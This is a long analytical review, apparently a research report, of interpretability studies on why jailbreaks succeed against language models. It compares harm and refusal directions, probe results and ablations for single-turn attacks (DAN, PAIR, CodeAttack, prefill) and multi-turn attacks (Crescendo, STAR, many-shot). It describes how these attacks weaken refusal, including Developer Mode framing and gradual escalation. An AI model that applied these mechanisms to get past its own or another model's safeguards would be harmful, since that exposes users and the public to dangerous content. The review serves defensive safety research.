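Averages over many prompts can hide that a single jailbreak works in several ways. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore looked for an explanation of each successful prompt. Their method, LOCA, starts with a plain request that the model refused and a jailbroken version that it answered. At each step, it sets one sparse autoencoder feature, at one token, to its value in the plain request. It picks the change predicted to move the model's first output word closest to a refusal, then recalculates and repeats.

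In Llama-3.1-8B, about six such changes were enough on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20. In early layers, the most useful changes were at tokens of the user's message. By the middle layers, they had shifted towards punctuation and the template tokens before the reply. This fits the idea that the model first processes the request and then forms the decision to refuse.

Kumar and Ahuja examine one request about illegal firearms, placed inside a prompt from AutoDAN, a method that evolves jailbreaks automatically. Two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature for harmless coding requests. The prompt told the model it was in "Developer Mode", which may explain why the coding feature was active. So this jailbreak seems to have worked by weakening the signal for harmful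 requests and making the request look like a coding task.

The interpretation is less certain in layer 3, where restoring refusal took five changes. The fifth strengthened a feature for generally harmless questions, and the researchers could not explain why that would lead to refusal. LOCA also counts a refusal as soon as the first output token matches the original one, even though a model can begin with "Sorry" and then answer anyway.

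### Signals during the reply

Chua and colleagues extended their measurements into the reply. A direction from the prompt might not work there, so they built new ones from averages over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. They obtained the harmful answers by removing the model's refusal direction. Before scaling each direction to length 1, the definitions are

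$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} = \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}.$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal and harm signals were both strong during replies to DAN and PAIR, even though PAIR had lowered the harm signal in the prompt. The harm signal was weaker in replies to CodeAttack, but still higher than in harmless replies. The refusal signal in CodeAttack replies is unclear, because it was weakly positive in the main comparison at layer 27 but negative on average across layers 24 to 32. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects harmful content while writing it, but too late to change its response.

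"Recognises" may be the wrong word, because the activation at a token in the reply depends heavily on the text at that point, and the text of a phishing email is harmful whether or not the model evaluates it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* shows this problem with a prefill attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attack lowered the projection onto a harm direction at the start of the reply from 2.80 to 0.22. Forcing the model to begin with "Here's a fun fact:" lowered it even more, to −0.82, so the measurement mostly reflected the opening words, and the drop under the attack is weak evidence of suppression.

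Chua and colleagues also plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which biases the readings upward. In Qwen2.5-7B, the harmfulness and refusal directions for the reply had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama. A strong harm signal in Qwen would therefore raise the refusal reading by itself.

He et al. tracked the signals token by token in single examples from Llama-2 7B. Under DeepInception, an attack that nests the request in layers of fiction, the reading indicated agreement throughout the reply, and the refusal head was never strongly active. Under AutoDAN, the refusal head was active at first and the model began by refusing, but the head's activity then faded and the model answered.

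This result and the return of both signals in Llama-3.1-8B could both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because the measurements, attacks and models differ. He et al. applied a probe fitted on the prompt to the tokens of the reply. That probe may track whether the model is agreeing or declining, so it could keep indicating agreement while another direction represented the harmful content.

The prefill study also tested adding the harm direction back at the reply positions during the attack. In layer 12, this restored refusal on 48% of harmful prompts, against an average of 14% for random directions of the same length. In layer 8, the figures were 33% and 16%. These results show that the harm direction can influence refusal during the reply, although random directions restored about a third to a half as many refusals.

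Adding the direction over the forced opening and roughly the next seven tokens restored refusal on 42% of prompts, about as many as adding it over the whole reply. Adding it over the second half of the reply restored refusal on only 6%, even at double strength. A harm signal that returns after the opening is therefore unlikely to stop the reply, which supports the "too late" part of Chua and colleagues' conclusion.

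A vector that captured the model's whole shift from refusing to complying restored refusal better than the harm direction did, so the decision to refuse evidently involves more than harm. The researcher computed the vector on one set of prompts and added it early in the replies to another. Refusal rose to 74%, while a random vector restored none. On harmless requests, refusal rose only from 12% to 18%.

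The following table brings the single-turn results together. A prefill comes after the prompt and so leaves both of its signals unchanged.

| Attack and model | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal before the reply | Signal during the reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN persona, Llama-3.1-8B | High | Low | Harm and refusal both high | Chua and colleagues |
| Role-play frames, three models | 75–85% of the plain difference | 9–25% of the plain difference | Not measured | Chowdhury and colleagues |
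| PAIR rewording, Llama-3.1-8B | Below harmless prompts | High | Harm and refusal both high | Chua and colleagues |
| CodeAttack, Llama-3.1-8B | Close to harmless prompts | Close to harmless prompts | Harm moderate, refusal unclear | Chua and colleagues |
| Prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unchanged | Unchanged | Low at the start, largely because of the forced words | *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* |
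| DeepInception, Llama-2 7B | Not separated from refusal | Refusal head at 10% of normal | Agreement throughout, in one example | He and colleagues |
| AutoDAN, Llama-2 7B | Not separated from refusal | Refusal head at 76% of normal | Refusal at first, then fading, in one example | He and colleagues |

### Training the signals to rise together

If a jailbreak works by separating harm from refusal, training that ties them together should make the model harder to jailbreak. Chua and colleagues tried this with a fine-tuning method, also called HARC. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refusal}}$ be the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions. The training penalty is

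$$L = \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{refusal}}).$$

A prompt with a harm similarity of 0.6 and a refusal similarity of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.4, all of it for weak refusal. For harmless prompts, the training penalises any positive similarity to either direction. The method applies the same rule during the reply. It also trains the model on refusals and keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

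The researchers had GPT-4o grade how harmful the replies were and rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They call this rescaled average an attack success rate, but it is not the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| DeepInception | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
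| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |

Llama's refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5%. Linking the signals accounts for only part of the gain in safety. Training Llama on refusals while keeping its harmless answers stable had already cut the PAIR score to 0.180 and the persuasion score to 0.130, and linking the signals cut them further, to 0.060 and 0.010.

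Results on CodeAttack barely improved, as one would expect if the model does not represent those prompts as harmful. This may be because the harmful training prompts did not include disguised code, so the model continued to treat such prompts like the harmless ones. Chua and colleagues instead argue that activations at right angles to both directions produce almost no training signal. That can't be right for this penalty, because a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are at right angles.

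If harm becomes visible only in the reply, linking the harm and refusal signals there should help more against CodeAttack than linking them in the prompt. It did in Llama, where the score (lower is better) was 0.220 with the link only in the reply and 0.270 with it only in the prompt. In Qwen, linking them only in the prompt worked better, with a score of 0.270, compared with 0.330 for the reply. The evidence that the harm signal in the reply can be used is therefore mixed.

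### What the reply leaves for the next turn

When a user who asked for a phishing email then asks about forging a prescription, the model can still attend to the email it wrote. Even if the first request hid its purpose, the email may supply a harm signal that the request lacked, which could make the model treat the new request as more suspicious.

The email could also have the opposite effect, because it is an example of the model complying. The prefill study gives some idea of how strong that influence can be within a reply. When the researcher stopped the early tokens of the reply from attending to the forced opening, refusal rose from 3% to 24%. When the researcher instead blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, refusal was 1%.

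In the same test on a version of the model without safety training, harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while it stayed at 64% in the control. So compliant text keeps a reply going mainly because language models tend to continue existing text, which doesn't require switching off a safety mechanism. A new user message interrupts that continuation, so the effect could be much weaker in the next turn.

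Both influences could operate at once, so the email might raise the harm projection at the question about prescriptions while the refusal projection falls. A high harm reading in the second turn could also come from the email alone, so a researcher would have to compare it with the reading for a harmless question asked after the same email.

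## Does the harm signal fade or grow during a multi-turn attack?

The harm signal can fade or grow, even in the same model, depending on how researchers measure it. Probes trained on single prompts tend to show the signal fading as the model processes more of the conversation, while directions fitted to multi-turn conversations show harmful and harmless conversations becoming easier to tell apart.

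A multi-turn attack spreads a harmful request over several messages. Most measurements have used Crescendo, which starts with innocent-looking questions and gradually moves towards its goal by building on the model's answers. Someone who wants a phishing email, for example, may never ask for one outright. Since no single message has to look harmful, the model's activations might never resemble those produced by a direct harmful request.

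### The same reply with more history

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) studied the multi-turn attack Crescendo on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version hardened with circuit breakers. This defence fine-tunes a model so that its activations on harmful text lie at right angles to the original model's, which disrupts the reply. In its developers' tests, single-turn attacks not used in training succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded in 54.2% of runs against the hardened model, compared with 64.2% against the original.

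For their main analysis, the Microsoft researchers carried out five attacks by hand because automatic graders sometimes used a different definition of success. One conversation ended with a phishing email, and the other four with content about firebombs, methamphetamine, firearm conversion and self-harm.

They then ran the final reply of each conversation through the model with different amounts of the preceding history. If $k$ is the number of turns included, $k = 1$ means only the last user message and the final reply, $k = 2$ adds the turn before, and so on up to the whole conversation. The words of the reply stay the same, so any change in its activations must come from the text before it. This avoids the problem with the prefill readings, which mostly reflected the forced opening words.

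The researchers trained a probe for each model to classify its activations. The training data was 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges, with every token of every reply treated as a separate example. The probes were small neural networks, so their output isn't a projection onto one direction. The probes reached accuracies of 0.997 and 0.999 on test data from the same source.

In both models, the probes generally labelled fewer tokens of the final reply harmful as $k$ increased. The drop was usually sharpest between one turn and two, but not in the firearm conversation. With the full history, the final replies were closer to the harmless training examples than to the harmful ones.

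Bullwinkel and colleagues took every reading from the last reply, so they did not track the harm signal from turn to turn. They found that the probe scores a harmful reply as less harmful when it follows the attack conversation than when it answers a plain request. This is often described as a signal that fades over the conversation, but the signal could also rise from turn to turn and still end up below its level for a plain request.

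The probes' near-perfect accuracy may also overstate how well they detect harmfulness. The researchers say they divided the tokens at random into training and test sets, so neighbouring tokens from one reply could appear in both. The harmful and harmless examples came from two different datasets, so a probe could do well by recognising the dataset. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it's hard to know how much the probes capture harmfulness and how much they capture some other difference between the training data and the Crescendo conversations.

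One such difference is that the probes were trained only on single-turn exchanges. The sharpest drop comes between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, where the input becomes multi-turn and stops resembling the training data.

### Which part of the history matters

Three variants of the experiment help to narrow this down. Each keeps the final reply and changes what comes before it.

| Change to the history | What the change removes | Tokens of the final reply labelled harmful |
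|---|---|---|
| Put the whole history into one user message | Boundaries between turns, and the markers of who wrote what | Almost the same as in the original conversation |
| Mask the model's earlier replies | The model's own text | More in some conversations, little change in others |
| Replace the history with the plain harmful request | The gradual build-up | Many more |

The readings stayed low in the single-message variant, which has the same format as the probes' training data (one user message and one reply). This shows that turn boundaries aren't responsible for the low readings, though the length and content of the history could be. The variant also suggests that the model doesn't give special weight to text marked as its own. Text in a user message had about the same effect as text in earlier replies, and the hardened model still complied with four of the five requests, refusing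 only the one about firearms.

Masking the earlier replies gave less uniform results. In the methamphetamine conversation, the share of harmful tokens rose, so the model's earlier answers had helped make the final one look harmless. In conversations where masking had little effect, Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the user's messages mattered most. If their mask only stopped the final reply from attending to the earlier replies, some of their content could still have reached the final reply through later user messages, and the experiment would understate the influence of the model's replies.

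The last variant produced the largest change. The probe gave the same phishing email a much higher harm score after a plain request for a phishing email than after the gradual conversation. Part of the rise may come from the request itself, since the tokens of the reply can attend to its wording. This could also explain why Crescendo works. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that because no message contains explicit harmful content, the activations stay in a harmless region and the model complies. On their account, the conversation contains everything needed for a harmful answer by the last turn, without having left that region.

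The explanation fits their data, but they did not test it by intervening, for example by pushing the activations back towards the harmful region during the final turn and seeing whether the model refuses. Five conversations on two versions of one model are also a small sample for a general claim about multi-turn attacks.

### Harmful conversations become easier to separate

Husieva and Alvarez (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They write that harmful conversations become easier to distinguish as they go on, so multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

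Their study, done at the technology company TELUS Digital, is much broader. It covers Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and three automated attack methods: Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. ActorAttack approaches the goal indirectly and holds the harmful part back until late, while X-Teaming plans a strategy and then carries it out turn by turn. They ran each method 20 times on each goal, with up to ten turns per attempt.

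At each turn the researchers gave the model one of four versions of the conversation so far:

- the full history;
- only the current message;
- the goal stated plainly after several harmless filler turns;
- the full history compressed into one user message.

The filler version separates the effect of a message's position from the effect of the content before it. A plain request sent as the sixth message follows five turns of text, just like the last message of an attack, but those turns don't lead up to it.

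They then computed three harmfulness directions by difference in means at the last token of the user's message. One came from single prompts, one from the same prompts after filler turns, and one from the final turns of full conversations. All three used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals that shared a topic. To test the directions, they calculated AUROC at early, middle and late stages on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from a different collection.

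Separation was weakest in the early stage of the attack and clearly better in the middle and late stages, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. It was also best in the model's middle and later layers. Across models and attacks, AUROC was highest with the full history and generally lower when the history was removed or compressed into one message. The direction fitted to the final turns did best overall, while the other two directions varied more and were less reliable in early layers.

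Removing the earlier turns reduces the separation, which is evidence that the increase doesn't come only from the wording of the latest message. Wording probably accounts for some of it, though. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later messages may state the harmful intent more explicitly, which would make them easier to classify.

There are three problems with reading the increase as a growing harm signal. First, the direction that showed the increase most strongly was fitted to final turns, so it should separate late turns better than early ones even if the model represented harm equally strongly throughout.

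The second problem is that the harmful and harmless test goals differ in topic, unlike the training pairs. The harmless goals include cooking a turkey, removing rust from a bike and Napoleon's invasion of Russia, while the researchers chose the harmful ones partly for their high scores on a moderation tool. As an attack approaches its goal, its topic becomes clearer, which makes the conversation easier to distinguish from one about cooking a turkey, whether or not the model represents any harm.

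A probe's high AUROC can come mostly from differences between collections of prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested an early-layer probe meant to detect harm. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.643, but it separated two entirely harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866. A middle-layer probe did much better on harm, at 0.933, but still scored 0.792 on the two harmless collections.

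The third problem is that the paper is inconsistent about where the measurements were made. Husieva and Alvarez report in the abstract that separation increased at the turn-end token, but according to the methods section, they computed the harmfulness directions at the last token of the message. Zhao and colleagues found that, for single prompts, the signal at the turn-end token mostly tracks whether the model will refuse, so a rise in separation there would mean something different from a rise at the last token of the message.

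In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that information about an attack builds up before the attack succeeds. They trained a detector on Qwen2.5-7B's activations just before each reply and matched the attacks with harmless conversations on the same topics. The detector tracks how the activations change from turn to turn and adds up small signs of risk. Its AUROC was about 0.91 on three collections of multi-turn attacks, with false alarms on 7% to 8% of harmless conversations. On average, it raised the alarm 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model first gave a harmful answer.

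Topic alone can't explain that result, but the style of the attacks might, since a program wrote many of them and a trained detector can learn that program's patterns. The detector also starts from five refusal directions and adds 64 learned features, so the result doesn't show that it detects harm in particular. Still, the activations evidently contain a usable warning before the model gives the harmful answer, in a conversation where a single-turn probe might detect little.

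### Separation can grow while the signal falls

The two main studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Husieva and Alvarez |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B and a hardened version | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B |
| Attacks | Five Crescendo conversations, written by hand | Three automated methods, 20 attempts per goal |
| Tokens measured | The final reply | Mainly the end of the user's message |
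| Source of the probe or direction | Single-turn exchanges | Single prompts and multi-turn conversations |
| What varies | Amount of history before a fixed reply | Stage of the conversation, and type of history |
| Measure | Share of tokens labelled harmful | AUROC against harmless conversations |
| Result | Falls with more history | Rises at later stages and with full history |

The last difference, between the share of scores above a fixed boundary and an AUROC, could by itself produce opposite conclusions. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when both sets of scores are low.

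Suppose a direction computed from single prompts gives plain harmful requests an average projection of 6 and plain harmless requests an average of 1. A probe that puts its boundary halfway between them calls anything above 3.5 harmful. Now take three attack conversations and three harmless ones, and read each at an early turn and a late turn:

| | Attack conversations | Harmless conversations | Attack average | Attacks above 3.5 | AUROC |
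|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early turn | 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.2 | 3.0 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Late turn | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 2.0 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 |

At the early turn, the attack scores higher than the harmless conversation in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. At the late turn, it scores higher in all nine, so the AUROC is 1.0. But the average attack score has fallen from 3.0 to 2.0, and the probe no longer flags any attacks. A researcher could use the same twelve scores to report either that the harm signal fades or that harmful conversations become perfectly separable from harmless ones.

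Fitting a new direction can widen the gap further. Suppose activations have two dimensions and single prompts differ in harmfulness only along the first. If late attack turns sit at (1, 4) and late harmless turns at (1, 0), the old direction gives both a projection of 1. A direction fitted to the late turns points along the second dimension and separates them, with projections of 4 and 0. But this separation doesn't establish that the second dimension represents harm, because it could represent the fact that someone has been steering the conversation.

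The directions from real attacks seem to differ in this way. Husieva and Alvarez found low to moderate cosine similarity between the harmfulness directions from their three attack methods, and X-Teaming's direction was nearly perpendicular to the other two. A direction from one method worked moderately well on another, but less well than on its own. A single shared harm signal should have produced more similar directions, so each direction probably contains much that is specific to its attack.

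### Evidence from other fixed references

If the source of the probe explains much of the conflict, a reference taken from single prompts should show the harm signal fading even when researchers read the user's message instead of the reply. *GRAF* (2025) offers a rough check. It plotted activations from Llama-3.1-8B and 70B for plain harmful requests, harmless requests with the same verb and format, and the final messages of a multi-turn attack with different amounts of history. A boundary fitted to the plain requests separated harmful from harmless almost completely. The attack messages lay closer to the harmless side, and more history moved them slightly further that way.

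That fits the fading result, although the shift with history was small and a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in the activations. Still, this finding means that the choice between user tokens and reply tokens can't explain the whole disagreement.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) measures conversations against another fixed reference, the average gradient for known unsafe prompts. The researchers used GradSafe, a detector that works with gradients, not activations. It calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make a compliant opening such as "Sure" more likely, and compares this change with that average. They used gradients from Llama 3.1 8B to score only the user's messages in each conversation, and compared the scores with those of 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of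 chat logs.

| Attack | One message at a time | Three messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 537 attacks written by people | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 149 successful Crescendo attacks | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Measured by AUROC, successful Crescendo attacks were indistinguishable from ordinary conversations when messages were scored one at a time, and ranked below them when three messages were scored together. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' formal, neutral wording and to the fact that the scoring left out the model's replies, where the harmful content usually appears first. Real users also write emotional or suspicious-looking messages that can score higher than a polished attack.

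The choice of harmless conversations also had a large effect. For human-written attacks, the three-message AUROC was 0.98 against synthetic small talk about subjects like cooking and travel, and 0.76 against the real conversations. The synthetic conversations were also shorter, so length contributed to the difference. The harmless test goals that Husieva and Alvarez used are closer to small talk than to WildChat, so the separation they measured would probably be lower in real use.

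On Llama, scoring longer windows of the conversation worked less well than scoring short ones. Sheta and colleagues think this is because harmless messages dilute the harmful part. On Qwen2.5-7B, scoring the whole history worked best, but the AUROC was only 0.59. The effect of extra history on a fixed detector therefore depends on the model, and extra history may affect a gradient score differently from an activation.

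Ordinary conversation can also move activations along a harm direction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, measured this in six models that were using tools. They computed the harm direction from the changes in activation between one step and the next, and added up each step's movement along it. If $\delta_i$ is the change in activation at step $i$ and $u$ is the direction, the total after step $t$ is

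$$A_t = \sum_{i \le t} \delta_i^{\top} u = (h_{t+1} - h_0)^{\top} u,$$

where $h_0$ is the activation before the first step and $h_{t+1}$ the latest one. The intermediate activations cancel, so the sum is just the distance travelled along the direction since the start.

On tasks where only about a quarter of the steps carried the attack, this total separated attacks from harmless runs poorly (AUROC 0.57–0.71). Harmless steps also had small projections, which added up over a long run and obscured the attack's signal. The researchers then removed from the direction the average movement of harmless steps and the main ways those steps vary, and AUROC rose to 0.90–0.98. Much of what they removed tracked the position in the conversation and the difference between tool outputs and user messages.

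On other tasks, where every turn advanced the attack, the uncorrected direction already separated harmful and harmless cases almost perfectly. So the harm reading at a late turn partly depends on the length of the conversation, and a researcher who sees it rise needs to check for the same rise in harmless conversations of equal length. An AUROC comparison includes this check if the harmless conversations are measured at the same stage.

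### User messages and replies

The two main studies also disagree about the effect of compressing the conversation into one message. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it made almost no difference, while Husieva and Alvarez found that it generally reduced AUROC. This may be because they measured different tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their measurement from the same long reply in both cases. Husieva and Alvarez took theirs from one token at the end of the user's message, and compression turns that message into a transcript several turns long. A token at the end of a transcript could easily represent something different from the same token at the end of a short question.

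The first study was also less able to detect a drop. If the probe already labels few tokens harmful in the ordinary Crescendo conversation, that number can't fall much further, whereas an AUROC that starts high can.

The harm signal can be stronger in the reply than in the user's message. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracked jailbreaks in three models and found that activations at the end of the prompt often overlapped with those for harmless requests. During the reply, they moved towards the harmful region, sooner in some models than in others. Chua and colleagues also measured strong harm signals in replies to role-play and reworded requests.

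Crescendo may differ because its earlier turns give the reply an innocent context. After several questions about a war, a description of how people once made a weapon can read as history, and the activations of its tokens reflect that context. A single-prompt jailbreak has only one turn to build such a context. Differences between the probes could explain the conflict equally well, since no one has applied the same probe to replies from both kinds of attack. Researchers could make that comparison with the fixed-reply method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, by placing the reply from a single-prompt jailbreak after its original prompt, after a plain request and after a gradual conversation.

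### Does a separable attack explain its own success?

Husieva and Alvarez infer from the growing separation between attacks and harmless chats that attacks succeed without suppressing the harm signal. This doesn't follow, because the example with twelve numbers shows that an attack can stand out clearly from harmless chats while its projection is far below that of the same request asked plainly. To support the claim, they would need to report the projections themselves, with the plain request as the baseline.

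A comparison between successful and failed attacks is also missing. Separating harmful conversations from harmless ones doesn't show why some attacks work and others fail. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examined these two questions separately, using a harmfulness score based on a model's attention. Among harmful prompts, the score's AUROC for identifying successful jailbreaks was below chance, so they tended to score lower than failed ones. If the same holds across several turns, a weaker harm signal may well contribute to success even when nearly every attack can be distinguished from ordinary conversation.

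Husieva and Alvarez computed a direction from successful and failed attacks, read at the end of the turn, which they treat as related to refusal. It separated conversations less reliably than the harmfulness directions did, and its cosine similarity with them was weak. They take this as evidence that harm and refusal remain partly distinct over several turns, in line with the single-turn results.

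But the direction is only a proxy for refusal. An automatic grader scored the final reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as success. A failed attack might therefore have ended in a refusal or in an answer too vague or mild to score 0.5, and averaging the two would blur any refusal signal. That could explain the low similarity even if the model doesn't represent harm and refusal separately. Measuring the established refusal direction at every turn would avoid this problem.

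When the model refuses a message, Crescendo deletes that exchange from the history and tries something else, so the early and middle turns that Husieva and Alvarez analysed are ones the model accepted. If harmful conversations are already separable at those turns, the model had some information about the attack while it was still answering, as Yan and colleagues' early alarms also suggest. But Husieva and Alvarez did not intervene on any of the directions, so their results can't establish whether that information influenced the answers.

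Both studies also end with the attack, so neither tests a further message on a different subject, such as a question about forging a prescription after the phishing email. The drop that Bullwinkel and colleagues found could depend on a history that leads naturally into the harmful reply. If so, an abrupt change of subject should remove most of the drop. If a long, agreeable conversation lowers the reading whatever its topic, the answer about prescriptions would also look less harmful.

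## What happens to the refusal direction from one turn to the next?

In the most detailed turn-by-turn measurement so far, almost all of the drop in the refusal signal came at the first message of the attack. The measurement stops once the model has fully complied, so it can't show whether refusal recovers afterwards.

### The fall at the first turn

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the refusal direction across the turns of their own role-play attack, STAR. A second language model writes the user's messages, and GPT-4o scores each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A run ends when a reply scores 5 or after seven turns. Against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack drew a reply scored 5 for 89.0% of 50 harmful requests.

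The researchers projected the model's activations onto the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. The final layer gave these values:

| Point in the conversation | Projection | Change | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 2.35 | | |
| Turn 1 | 0.13 | −2.22 | 94% |
| Turn 2 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 2% |
| Turn 3 | −0.0081 | −0.09 | 4% |

Li and colleagues call this a monotonic decay and attribute it to the model conditioning on its own earlier compliance. But most of the fall occurs by turn 1, when the model had written at most one reply. Their two-dimensional plot of the activations also shows one large jump followed by small steps, from which they conclude that an attack doesn't need to weaken refusal gradually.

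The first message words the request more softly than the plain version and places it in a professional role-play. Neither difference depends on earlier turns, and role-play had a similar effect in the single-turn tests by Chowdhury and colleagues. Little of the drop to 0.13 can therefore be carry-over. The drop also isn't strictly suppression, which requires the same request in both readings.

Only the two later changes could come from a growing conversation history. They are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues don't report how many conversations they averaged, how much the values varied or which token they measured. The choice of token matters a great deal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, harmless opening words alone pushed a harm reading below zero.

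Refusal is also hard to measure at the final layer, because a direction there may affect only the first word of the reply. But Li and colleagues found lower readings throughout the network, with the widest gap around layer 12, the layer where Arditi and colleagues got their direction for this model. The suppression is therefore probably real, even if the final-layer numbers are a poor measure of its size.

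### What counts as a low projection?

Zero has no special meaning for a raw projection, so the negative value at turn 3 does not by itself show that the model crossed a boundary. In the toy model at the start of this report, even the two harmless requests had positive projections, 1.0 and 1.4. To interpret 0.08 or −0.0081, a researcher would need the values for harmless conversations in the same layer, which Li and colleagues do not give. They note that ordinary technical discussions and creative writing also have low refusal projections, so a value near zero may just mean that the model detected nothing to refuse.

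A model's reading on the refusal direction can turn negative partway through a reply that declines a request. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests and then offer a safe alternative. The cosine similarity with their refusal direction started at about 0.08 to 0.10, crossed zero around the 25th token and settled near −0.05. By then the model had finished refusing and was describing something it could help with. Readings taken at different points in a reply may therefore differ even when the model's decision hasn't changed.

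An attack can also succeed without a low refusal projection. Li and colleagues made the same measurement for two other multi-turn attacks, X-Teaming and ActorAttack. The strongest conversations from both kept clearly positive projections, although X-Teaming succeeded on 85.5% of the 50 requests and ActorAttack on 79.0%, not far below STAR. This resembles the single-turn results for PAIR, where the refusal signal stayed high but the model complied. A signal to agree may outweigh refusal in these attacks too, but no one has measured both signals across their turns.

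Husieva and Alvarez also studied X-Teaming and ActorAttack, but their refusal-related direction reflects only how a whole conversation ended, so it can't show whether the model was closer to refusing at turn 2 than at turn 4.

### How much depends on the history?

Li and colleagues removed parts of STAR one at a time and measured the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B still fully complied with. They used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, on which the complete attack succeeded 94.0% of the time.

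| Part removed | Fall in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation history | 25.5 |
| Retries after a setback | 19.7 |
| Role | 17.8 |
| Feedback that keeps the conversation on course | 14.7 |
| Softer wording | 11.6 |

Removing the history had the largest effect, lowering the success rate by 25.5 points, from 94.0% to about 68%. Li and colleagues conclude that the collapse of refusal "fundamentally relies" on accumulated turns. But most requests still succeeded when the model saw only one message at a time, which is consistent with the projection having already collapsed at turn 1.

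In a second set of tests, the researchers kept the final message fixed and edited the conversation before it. Shuffling the earlier parts lowered compliance substantially, even though the content was the same. Cutting each part to 30% or 50% of its length also lowered compliance. Keeping only the last two parts produced less compliance than keeping only the last one.

These tests are good evidence that the earlier text affects the answer, because the final message never changes. They are weaker evidence about refusal, because a shuffled or truncated story is harder to follow, and the model may give a vaguer, lower-scoring answer without being any more likely to refuse. Li and colleagues scored the replies in these tests but didn't report projections onto the refusal direction. If the projection rose when they shuffled the history, that would support their explanation. If it didn't change,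 that would suggest the scores fell because the story was harder to follow.

The history's effect is carry-over within a single attack. Every STAR message restates the role and pursues the same goal, so part of a low reading at turn 3 can come from the third message itself. The attack also replaces refusals in the stored history with harmless text, which an ordinary chat service wouldn't do for a user. A run ends at full compliance, so it includes no later message on the same subject or an unrelated one.

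Li and colleagues also compare the process to Bayesian updating, in which safety training supplies an initial belief and each turn adds evidence for complying. They use the comparison to explain both the sudden fall at the start and the gradual fall afterwards. Because it fits both equally well, it can't help us decide which one matters.

### One harmless turn before the request

STAR has no control in which the same harmful request follows a harmless conversation. Kwon and colleagues ran a small version of this control on Llama-3.1-8B, placing one harmless question on a related topic, together with the model's answer, before each harmful request.

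Their refusal direction compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it accepted, so harmfulness itself should largely cancel out. The score for an input $x$ is its average cosine similarity with this direction over all $L$ layers:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \cos\!\left(h^{l}(x), v^{l}\right),$$

where $h^l(x)$ is the activation at the last token and $v^l$ is the refusal direction in layer $l$. A score above zero counts as a refusal signal.

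| Requests | Positive when asked alone | Positive after one harmless turn |
|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Both | 93.0% | 89.5% |

The signal disappeared for only 3.5% of requests, so an extra turn on the same topic does little by itself. However, the test could miss a partial drop, because a score that fell from 0.20 to 0.05 would still count as positive. Kwon and colleagues also tested only one earlier turn, while attacks often use several.

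### Repeated examples of compliance

Many-shot jailbreaking places a long series of harmful questions, each with a compliant answer, before the request. The final request can stay the same while the number of examples changes, so this attack is a better test of gradual change than STAR. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the activation at the last token of the same request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

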